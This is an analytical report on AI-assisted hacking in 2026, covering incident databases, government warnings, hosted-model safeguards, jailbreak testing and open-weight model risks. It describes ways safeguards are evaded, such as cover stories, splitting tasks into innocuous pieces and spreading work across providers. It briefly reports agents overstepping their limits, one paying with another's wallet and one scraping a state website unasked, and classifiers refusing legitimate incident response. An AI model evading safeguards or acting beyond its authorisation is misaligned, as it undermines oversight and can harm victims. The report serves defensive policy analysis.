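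CyberScoop summarises the report as showing that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals, which is probably too strong. The undergraduates illustrate Anthropic's point, since producing exploits used to be specialist work. But Anthropic sees what people ask Claude to do, and a good intelligence agency also has advantages that a model doesn't supply, including patience, money, and legal protection at home.

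In a separate 2026 analysis of malicious users on its service, Anthropic found that it could distinguish the most dangerous ones by the techniques they asked about, but not by whether they used the model directly or through a coding agent. It predicted that as more attackers learned to ask for the same things, they would differ mainly in the software they built around the model to link the stages of an attack, but such software was free to download within months.

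### The autumn of 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency links the rise to "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs turn a language model into an agent for breaking into networks, and most were written for security testers. Artex attracted the most attention. Attackers reportedly used it to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

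According to the NCSC, attackers paired these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models" or with access to hosted models that they bought from illegal resellers. The agency didn't say what share of the attacks used each. That share matters for the access claim because developers can act only against the resellers.

NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reports that the agents exploited no new weaknesses and ran tools that a typical attacker could already get. It still credits the frameworks with "an uplift in capability", which may lie in the amount of work they can do. A person trying known weaknesses one by one gets bored, misses some and has to sleep. An agent tries them all, learns from each failure and moves on to the next company for very little money. It can then find within minutes a forgotten password or an unprotected server that might have gone unnoticed for years.

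Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network, from which people or agents could go further. The attacks were noisy and so easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that future frameworks might be quieter. It thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

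Three weeks earlier, the same agency had sounded less sure that anything had changed. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the NCSC expected a surge in incidents, but that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in vulnerabilities that software makers were finding and fixing. The two statements can both be true, because the earlier one compared exploitation with the number of newly discovered flaws, while the attacks the agency described on 24 November used old ones. The earlier statement also accompanied the NCSC's annual review, which covers the year to 31 August, just before the rise began.

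Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, November 2026). At that pace, October's total would be about 1,600, at least eight times the spring's monthly figure. The regulator counted these breaches in both periods whether or not they involved AI, so the figures are better evidence of a real increase than a list of AI cases would be, but worse evidence about its cause. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but nobody has shown how many, and a break-in at one company that stores data for hundreds of others can produce hundreds of reports.

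Criminal groups also left some direct evidence. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes servers left open to view by ransomware affiliates, who carry out attacks with a gang's software in return for a share of the ransom. The affiliates had used AI agents to target an estimated 62 organisations, with a person approving the steps. Not all of these were necessarily broken into, but the number targeted is twice that of the Chinese state espionage group a year before.

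On 1 December, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney confirmed that intruders apparently using AI tools had compromised some data on federal networks, according to Global Rift's *"Black October" Shows How AI Is Changing the Economics of Hacking* (2026). The FBI warned on 5 December, according to *Newsweek*, that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

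The October disclosures nicknamed "Black October" were largely unrelated. The most serious concerned php2shell, a pair of flaws about ten years old in PHP, a programming language that roughly 70% of websites use. Researchers found the flaws with the help of AI models before attackers did. Global Rift reports that attackers moved to exploit them within hours. According to Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had seen no exploitation on 21 October but confirmed it on 26 October and gave federal agencies three days to fix their systems. Attackers may well have started before CISA noticed. On either account, many website owners had less than a week to install the patch.

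Other incidents from the same month were human error or involved AI agents that nobody had told to attack anything. An OpenAI research agent paid the fees for a coding task with cryptocurrency from a wallet that wasn't its own, though the coins came from a test network and had little real value. An Anthropic model working on a statistics project collected vote counts from a State of Georgia website without being asked to, and early reports that it had bypassed a paywall were wrong. These incidents are worrying for other reasons, but they don't show criminals gaining anything from a model, so they shouldn't be counted when "Black October" is cited as a measure of misuse.

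People also blamed AI for things it hadn't done. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused any of them. AI was indirectly connected to at least one outage, because the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

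### What the counts can show

The fullest public list of cases is *AI Hacking Incidents*, a database that the security writer Daniel Miessler launched in November 2026. It collects published reports of attacks in which the attackers used, or probably used, AI, and records how much of the work the AI did.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI carried out at least part of the attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
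| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026 (to 17 November) | 177 | 79 | 45% |

In 25 of the 289 cases the AI ran the attack on its own, in 67 it worked semi-autonomously, and in the remaining 197 it assisted a person. The rise in the last column is consistent with the test results, since models could not complete a simulated break-in before 2026. The total is harder to interpret because, as Miessler (2026) admits in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, the database has gaps and errors. According to a warning on the site, it also counts only what people noticed and wrote up. Security firms and journalists were looking much harder for AI in 2026 than in 2024, and would have found more of it even if criminals had changed nothing.

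All five entries from 2023 and ten of the 27 from 2024 involve faked voices or faces, such as a cloned voice in a false kidnapping, and not language models writing code. The number of entries also doesn't measure damage, because a failed attempt to impersonate a company's chief executive counts the same as an espionage campaign against 30 organisations.

The evidence behind each entry varies as well. Miessler's site grades 146 of the 289 cases as confirmed, meaning that the model's developer, the victim, a government or the main investigator said that attackers used AI and gave evidence for it. Another 110 are inferred from what the attackers left behind, such as comments in a program that look model-written. Such clues are getting weaker because much ordinary software now contains code written by models, and a criminal can copy that code without using a model. The other 33 are only suspected,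 sometimes because the attacker claimed to have used AI. Only 57 of the 289 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers.

Most reports don't say which model the attackers used. The database names a model for 119 cases and none for 170. This leaves a large gap in the evidence on the access claim, and the named cases may not be representative. Developers of hosted models can search their own records, and several publish what they find, but they see only their own customers. When OpenAI bans a group, it doesn't know whether the group moves to Anthropic's Claude, and neither company can see what anyone does with an open-weight model on a private computer. Investigators learn about that mainly by luck, as when the ransomware affiliates left their servers open, or when malware such as PROMPTSTEAL contains the name of the model it calls. Hosted models will therefore make up a larger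 share of recorded misuse than of actual misuse.

The developers' reports are also biased towards cases that ended well, because a developer can describe an operation only after detecting it. The reports therefore can't show what fraction of operations a developer disrupts. Anthropic also has some interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it catches people who abuse them, and its reports do both. This is not a reason to disbelieve the cases, several of which led to warnings to named authorities and victims.

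Miessler keeps a second list that avoids part of this problem by tracking attack software instead of models. It covers 154 freely available agent frameworks. Fourteen of them, fewer than one in ten, have turned up in reported attacks by 26 different groups, and seven have been linked to confirmed breaches. A single popular framework can still do a great deal of harm, as Artex did.

### Extra harm or the same harm with new tools

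An attack that involves AI might have been possible without it. If a gang that used to break into 20 companies a year with ordinary tools now breaks into the same 20 with an AI agent, the share of its attacks that involve AI rises from zero to 100%, but the harm stays the same. Nearly every programmer now uses a language model for something, including criminals who write code. Before long, almost all attacks may be "AI-assisted", and we would then learn very little about an attack from that label.

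Much of the record looks like substitution. WormGPT's customers could have got similar emails elsewhere, and the state groups of 2024 used ChatGPT for routine tasks. The Chinese group of 2025 used common tools against the kinds of target that intelligence agencies have pursued for decades. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but thinks it unlikely to change their goals.

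Attackers also seem to have made little use of the skill that alarmed people most about Mythos, finding previously unknown flaws. In a September post, *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, the security analyst Sanabria (2026) noted that attacks through such flaws had not increased. Sanabria guessed that criminals don't bother to look for new flaws while years-old ones still earn them money. This is plausible, and it fits the NCSC's account of the autumn. It is less comforting than a lack of ability would be, because it implies that attackers will start looking for new flaws once defenders have fixed the old ones.

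But substitution doesn't rule out added harm. A tool that reduces the work each attack takes lets the same people attack more victims, including small organisations that weren't worth the effort before. One extortionist reached 17 organisations with Claude Code, and the hacker in the OALABS case broke into at least 14 companies with modest skills. Those numbers are not unheard of for a skilled criminal, but they are high for one person with limited ability, and it is hard to believe that either attacker would have managed the same without AI.

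The British ransomware seller is the clearest example of a model adding to a criminal's abilities, because Anthropic could see that the seller failed at the basic parts and relied on the model to finish them. The added harm is still uncertain, because criminals could already rent ransomware from established gangs, so some of the seller's customers would have bought it elsewhere.

The best way to tell whether attackers have merely changed their tools is to compare total breaches and losses, whatever tools were used, with the totals expected from earlier years. Japan's breach reports come closest to this measure, and they rose sharply. If other countries' figures show the same jump in the same weeks, it will be hard to argue that a change of tools is all that happened. But 16 days of reports from one country are too little to decide the question, particularly since a single large break-in might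 account for many of them.

The rise began in September, soon after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and at about the time when attackers took up frameworks such as Artex. Cheap open models and the weaknesses that the attackers exploited had been around for much longer, so the rise may have come from new software that let people with little skill use a capable model. The NCSC's description of the attacks supports this. However, the agency has not said which open models the attackers were running, so the public record does not yet show whether GLM-5.3 made a difference or whether an older model would have done just as well.

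## What safeguards on hosted models prevent

The attackers the NCSC described in November 2026 either ran open models or bought access to hosted ones from illegal resellers. A developer's safeguards can hinder only the second group, so the strength of those safeguards settles only part of the premise that safeguards fail or the model has none. Anthropic's chief executive is confident about that part, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on what safeguards its developer puts in place and how the developer tests them (Amodei, 2026).

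Developers usually combine several safeguards. Some act on a single message before the user sees an answer, and others need days of records.

### From the first request to a ban

Refusal training acts first because it is part of the model itself. The model has only the conversation as evidence, including whatever reason the user gives. That is enough to turn away someone who openly asks for ransomware, but refusal training works much less well against a user who has a believable cover story, which the model can't check, or who splits a job into pieces that each look harmless. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) also notes that some models answered certain malicious requests even when the user tried no trick.

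Classifiers are separate systems that check a model's inputs and outputs and can block an answer before it reaches the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes one such system. The two products share the same weights, but Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with cyber safeguards and gave a small number of vetted partners Mythos 5 without them. On Fable 5, a detector that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second language model trained to recognise malicious cyber work. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. Anthropic weighted the training examples towards long agent tasks, because those make widespread abuse possible.

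When the classifiers flag a request, Fable 5 usually passes it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing. Anthropic tested this on ExploitBench, which divides building an exploit into 16 measurable steps. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 completed 10.75 steps on average, and Opus 4.8 completed 5.56. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts at these tasks. Someone who triggers the classifiers therefore still gets a model that completes about half as many steps as Mythos 5.

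The 99% rate is also a best case, because nobody in the test was trying to disguise the work. The classifiers took an average of 27 turns to react, in attempts that could last 300 turns, and Anthropic doesn't report how far the model had got by then.

In July 2026 Anthropic published a list of what these classifiers should block. They should always stop work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing malware, evading antivirus software or moving stolen data off a victim's computers. They should also stop exploit development and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems), although security professionals routinely do both. Lower-risk work, such as scanning publicly reachable systems, gets through only some of the time. The classifiers don't cover scams and social engineering that involve no malware, so good results on hacking requests are not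 evidence that they block phishing, the oldest criminal use of language models.

Account monitoring covers a longer period. A reviewer or an automated system looking at a month of one customer's activity can connect requests that seemed innocent separately. Fable 5 came with a requirement that Anthropic keep users' data for 30 days, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Records like these make such a review possible. But monitoring usually works after the model has answered, and a handful of the intrusions in the Chinese espionage operation of 2025 succeeded despite it. Attackers can also divide their work among providers. The hacker in the OALABS case used models from two companies, so neither company's records showed the whole campaign.

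A ban ends the use of one account. If the attacker can open another in five minutes with a prepaid card, the ban does little more than interrupt their work. Identity checks make each replacement account harder to get, because the attacker has to steal, rent or fake a verified identity.

Developers can also use identity checks to learn who is making a request, which no classifier can determine from the text. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to keep blocking high-risk work such as exploit development until the company can better limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy. In the meantime, it directs professionals to Opus 4.8 through its Cyber Verification Program, one of several trusted-access programmes. Checking people at sign-up doesn't help if someone steals a verified customer's password or if the customer is a criminal.

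Finally, a developer can change a hosted model after releasing it. Anthropic monitors outsiders' discoveries through HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws, and can retrain its classifiers when someone finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For Fable 5.1, which was better at hacking than Fable 5, Anthropic made the classifiers more cautious about borderline requests, but reports that they wrongly blocked requests less often than Fable 5's did at launch.

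### How long experts need to break them

AISI measures safeguards by having its specialists attack them, with the developers' cooperation. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of malicious requests. By December 2025 AISI had found one in every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

But the effort needed to bypass safeguards had risen sharply. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to bypass the first system's safeguards, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

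Both of those tests concerned biological misuse, which developers defend against more heavily than almost anything else, so their results can't be applied to hacking. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, puts the time needed for a jailbreak at 5 hours for requests about biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI attributes part of the difference to how many harmless uses a subject has. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a developer can block nearly all such questions without inconveniencing many users. Millions of programmers ask about security flaws, so cyber safeguards will probably remain easier to bypass, even at a company that puts equal effort into both.

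More capable models don't necessarily have better safeguards. Using results from a public contest, AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks, and found almost no relationship. Differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). Some recent systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money the developer puts into building and testing them. This counts against the inevitability argument, because it makes the weakness of a given hosted model largely a result of its developer's choices.

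The best measurement of safeguards against hacking comes from the June 2026 launch of Fable 5. The security news site SC Media reports that AISI tested the final version and, within a few hours, had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days, AISI had extended the method to malicious tasks that took several steps and used tools. It did not get the model to complete a long malicious task from start to finish.

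That is better than 10 minutes, but how much better is unclear. AISI called the findings interim, said it had adapted its methods to a new kind of test in a short time, and warned against comparing the hours with those from its other tests. Anthropic concluded from all its evidence that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Specialists had a partial jailbreak on the first day, so "extremely difficult" seems generous for the single questions and fairer for complete attacks. CyberScoop noted at the time that Anthropic had said it found no universal jailbreak but not whether anyone had found partial ones, and that researchers had consistently broken older models.

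There is no comparable public figure for the strongest OpenAI models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results from the hardest simulated network don't reflect what the models do in public deployment, where the safeguards are on.

### Whom a beatable safeguard still stops

AISI has broken every system it has tested, but its testers are experts, and safeguards that take an expert seven hours to break still stop most criminals. The testers also had permission, whereas a criminal who spends seven hours experimenting on a hosted model sends a long series of suspicious requests from an account that the developer can close at any moment.

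The time an expert needs to jailbreak a model hardly matters for unskilled attackers, who will either give up or use a jailbreak that someone else has found. Public jailbreaks are therefore a much bigger problem than difficult ones. The first system in AISI's comparison was jailbroken in 10 minutes because the hard part had already been done and published. The developer of a hosted model can fix the weakness, and everyone who relied on the shared method then has to wait for a new one. How well safeguards hold back unskilled attackers therefore depends heavily on how quickly the developer hears about a jailbreak and acts.

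In July Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 (harmless) to 4 (critical). A jailbreak scores higher if it takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have, works on more kinds of task, takes less effort to turn into an attack, or is easier to find. If it adds nothing to existing tools, it scores 0 no matter how easily it works.

Anthropic illustrates the last rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. It would have been serious if a jailbreak had led a model to discover the flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak producing the same answer today would score 0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. The scale in effect measures marginal risk, so a jailbreak's score can fall over time without any change to the model.

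Around the time Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, which the US government had restricted in June, it examined a report that someone had got past the model's safeguards. In one instance, Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in the report, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit. The safeguards had therefore failed to block only output that an attacker could have got from a weaker model. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and the comparison is simple enough for others to repeat.

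Safeguards could probably affect moderately skilled criminals most, because these criminals can do more with a strong model than without one and want to use it repeatedly. Suppose each working session carries a 1% chance of getting the attacker banned. An attacker has a 99% chance of completing one session without a ban, about a 37% chance of completing 100, and about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000. These figures assume that the risks are independent, but a trick that gets past a classifier once will often work again. A banned attacker can also open another account. Still, a risk too small to deter someone who needs one session can ruin a campaign against dozens of companies.

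The OALABS case shows that flagging violations works only if somebody acts on the flags. The models flagged violations at roughly the rate in the example, and the hacker still finished. Cutting off the account at the second or third flag might have protected several of the victims, but doing the same to every account with a similar record could also cut off honest testers.

State hackers can easily spend a week on a jailbreak. Detection should worry them more, because a hosted model's developer has a record of what they asked, which may include whom they were attacking and how. Anthropic used such records in 2025 to warn the targets of the espionage campaign. Saxe argued that skilled attackers would avoid hosted models, and an intelligence agency has good reason to do so for its most sensitive work. Safeguards then push the agency towards models it can run privately, rather than stopping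 it, and how much it loses depends on how far those models are behind hosted ones.

### Whether safeguards fail in the end

The record up to the end of 2025 fully supports the claim that safeguards fail, if "fail" means that specialists eventually get through. AISI has never reported a system whose safeguards held. But this alone doesn't show that AI-enabled malware and hacking were inevitable. A jailbreak in a government laboratory would also have to lead to a criminal with a working tool, and the time this takes matters.

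AISI argues that safeguards can be useful even if they all fail. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly as methods improve, so more and more developers can afford to reproduce that ability, and ensuring that they all add safeguards becomes nearly impossible. But strong safeguards on the most capable and most widely used models can delay the point at which malicious use becomes cheap. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can use the same ability and governments can prepare.

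On this view, a safeguard has to last only until a comparable model is available without one. In December 2025 AISI cited outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind. If so, a jailbreak discovered a year after release would hardly matter, but one that became public in the first week would remove almost all of the protection those months provide. By that standard, Fable 5's safeguards did moderately well. Specialists partly broke them within days, but no public evidence shows that anyone defeated them completely in the months that followed, and Anthropic reported no sign of a critical jailbreak in the successor model. This lack of evidence is weak support, since a criminal with a good jailbreak would keep it secret.

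On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed in an essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The pause pushed back some launches and will last until the classifiers improve. It is separate from the delay of at least six weeks that Anthropic announced for its next model at the same time.

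Supporters of the inevitability argument can fairly cite Anthropic's conclusion that its classifiers were falling behind its models, since Anthropic has invested as visibly in classifiers as any developer. AISI had pointed out a year earlier that a more capable model can be easier to misuse than its predecessor if it understands things that a weaker monitoring model misses. An unchanged classifier that was adequate in June may therefore be inadequate by November. Classifiers also need to catch a larger share of misuse as models become more capable, because missing 1% does more damage when the model can take over a hardened company network.

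Yet the pause also shows that weak safeguards don't have to lead to malicious access, a possibility the argument tends to omit. A developer that tests its classifiers and finds them inadequate can withhold the model, so that criminals gain nothing from the failure. In at least this case, Anthropic withheld its models voluntarily and at some cost in sales.

It is harder to know how much the pause will achieve. Amodei didn't name the standard that the classifiers missed, so outsiders can't tell how far short they fell or, when releases resume, whether Anthropic has fixed the problem. A company under pressure from competitors has a motive to decide that its filters are good enough. Anthropic also benefits from being seen as careful, and the essay openly describes a strategy of using such examples to influence the rest of the industry. The pause didn't cover models already on sale, which suggests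 that Anthropic still considered their safeguards acceptable.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), a persistent critic of Anthropic, calls the company's best practices "woefully inadequate" for what is coming, but grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. The remark is about AI risks in general. For hacking, it looks somewhat optimistic given the autumn's attacks, though the share of those attacks that went through guarded models is unknown.

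### What the filters cost defenders

A developer can make almost any classifier catch more attacks by lowering its threshold for blocking requests. With what Anthropic calls a "safety margin," the classifier blocks requests that are probably fine unless they look very clearly safe. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and acknowledges that it blocks many harmless uses the company would prefer to allow.

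Mowshowitz estimated that Fable 5's filters for cybersecurity, biology and AI development together fired on about 5% of an ordinary user's requests. Malicious requests are rare, so most of the people a filter stops have done nothing wrong. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a filter catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would catch 99 of the 100 malicious ones and flag about 50,000 harmless ones, or roughly 500 harmless requests for each malicious one caught. If it wrongly flagged only 1%, that ratio would still be about 100 to one.

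Most users can tolerate the filters' mistakes because a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8 and still gets an answer. Mowshowitz points out that the realistic alternative to Fable 5 with clumsy filters was having no Fable 5 and using Opus for everything, not getting the unguarded Mythos 5. False alarms are a bigger burden for security analysts, who work all day with the material that the filters screen for. Someone who writes accounting software may see one false alarm a month.

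In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing company. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted to use a language model to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried leading hosted models, but the analysis meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, as the company put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

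The team turned to Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. It helped them do in hours what would usually take days. Running the model privately also kept the intruder's data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, from leaving the company.

Fortune (2026) reports that this part of the story, in which an American company under attack found American models unusable and a Chinese one helpful, attracted more attention than the break-in. Hugging Face did not name the providers. It passed its experience on to them and wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to choose a capable model that they can run themselves, and to test it before they need it.

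The refusals look like mistakes even by the standards of a cautious developer. Anthropic's July list of harmless uses that its classifiers should allow includes log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart to study it. It isn't known whether Claude was among the models that refused, but a filter can block work its developer means to allow when that work consists of reading thousands of lines of attack code.

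It is unclear how much the refusals hindered Hugging Face, because the company doesn't say how long it spent on the hosted models before switching. It probably wasn't very long, and a model some way behind the best is good enough for reading logs. The company was also unusually well prepared, with its own hardware and a staff who work with open models every day. A hospital or town council would have had trouble running a model of that size at all, let alone during an attack. A defender who needed the strongest available model, for instance to understand a previously unseen flaw, would have had no equally good substitute.

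The intruder did not have this problem. Hugging Face didn't know at the time whether the agent ran on a jailbroken hosted model or an open one, but noted that no usage policy restrained it either way. If an attacker already has an unguarded model that is good enough for the job, a filter on a hosted model that blocks an incident responder delays the defence without preventing any harm. Such a filter is much easier to justify on a model that can do things no unguarded model can, because the people it wrongly blocks lose some time, while the attackers it stops have no equivalent model to use instead.

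## What changes when a model's weights are published

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on their own computers. The developer can't see what these users ask the model to do, close their accounts, or improve the filters when somebody finds a way past them.

If the Chinese espionage group of 2025 had run an open-weight model privately, no developer would have had the records that let Anthropic warn the targets. Classifiers also become unreliable. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can publish filters alongside its weights, but anyone running the model can easily switch them off.

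Some of this control passes to other companies. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies, which can monitor their customers and close accounts much as a developer can. An attacker can avoid a strict host by choosing a lax one or by renting hardware to run the model on.

Refusal training is the main safeguard that remains after a model's weights are published, because it is part of the weights. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, tested this safeguard in GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers added a publicly known jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build exploits as an agent and had no openly malicious purpose. CAISI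 treats these results as a minimum estimate of how easily people can misuse the model, because it tested only what they could get by prompting. People can also train the refusals out of the published weights, or download a copy from someone who already has.

### Why a developer can't take the weights back

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer can stop offering such a model and ask websites to remove it, but it can't reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. Publishing a safer version doesn't help much, because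 attackers can keep the old one.

The best unguarded model available to attackers can therefore only get better. A developer has to decide to withhold weights again with every new model, but publishing them takes only one decision. This strengthens the "only a matter of time" version of the inevitability argument, which requires just one capable developer to publish.

The danger from a published model can still change, though the original developer no longer controls how. As software makers fix the flaws the model can find, it becomes less useful for attacking up-to-date systems. But other people can make it more dangerous by training it further or writing better agent software for it, as the makers of Artex and similar frameworks did for language models generally.

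### Safeguards that might survive

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in making open-weight models safer, in five groups, the first of which concerns training data. The effects of filtering that data seem to last best when developers remove an entire field of science or engineering, and much less well for narrow topics or for habits such as refusing requests. The results also depend on the details, since one attempt at filtering for gpt-oss had little effect. The filter used in the *Deep Ignorance* biology experiments took less than 1% of the computing needed for training but removed many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can work for hacking at all, because offensive and defensive skills are so closely connected.

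The second group consists of training methods meant to make a model resist later tampering. Casper and colleagues write that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so these methods can at best make tampering impractical. That could stop an individual criminal with little money. It helps less if one skilled person removes the safeguards and shares the modified model. This seems to happen, since Hugging Face has thousands of models whose safeguards were deliberately removed.

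The other groups mainly give developers and researchers better information. Tampering evaluations measure what a model can do after someone has tried to remove its safeguards. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusals in place for its tests, but this probably didn't make much difference because the model refused so little agent work. In a staged release, a developer gives partial access first and watches for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. Provenance and forensic methods help researchers trace where a model has gone and how people use it, but by then it is too late to withdraw the model.

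None of these methods can currently stop a determined attacker from using an open-weight model for hacking, so how much attackers gain from publication depends mostly on how capable the model is.

### Measuring the lag

In July 2026, AISI published its first public measurement of how long open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking. The paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each, AISI looked for a closed model that performed about equally well and counted the months between the two release dates.

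One part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill such as attacking a web application or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI rated 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task.

The other part used cyber ranges, including "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that Mythos Preview had completed in April. The network has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take it over. Each model had ten runs.

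AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in the same month, a few days before its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results for the same range. The table shows the lags from all three studies. Its last row is calculated from AISI's earlier results for Opus 4.6.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
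|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's hacking tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's tests in all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's 70 short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | "The Last Ones" | none (worse than Sonnet 4.5) | more than 7 months |
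| Kimi K3 | "The Last Ones", average progress | Opus 4.6 | 5 months |

AISI summarises its results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one full-length attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models on other companies' servers, so its actual costs may have differed. An attacker who can afford one attempt with Opus 4.5 could pay for about 70 with V4-Pro, which makes up for some of the difference in skill if failed attempts don't alert anyone.

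AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. It trusts the range results less than the short-task results because it has only a few ranges. The test can't show whether GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11 because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long task. Nobody was defending the networks. The study also compared the open models with closed ones from before the big jump in April, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat that jump.

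A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean that open models have come closer in ability. At the 8-month doubling time that AISI estimated in November 2025, a lag of 6 to 10 months means that closed models could handle security tasks about 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open models could. At its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. This rough calculation suggests that the lag was shrinking but the gap in ability was not. The lag matters more to defenders, because faster progress in models doesn't by itself speed up the installation of patches.

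### Why different tests give different lags

Open models look better on short tasks than on long ones. A short task tests one skill, but a 32-step attack also requires the model to spend hours keeping track of its plan and recovering from mistakes.

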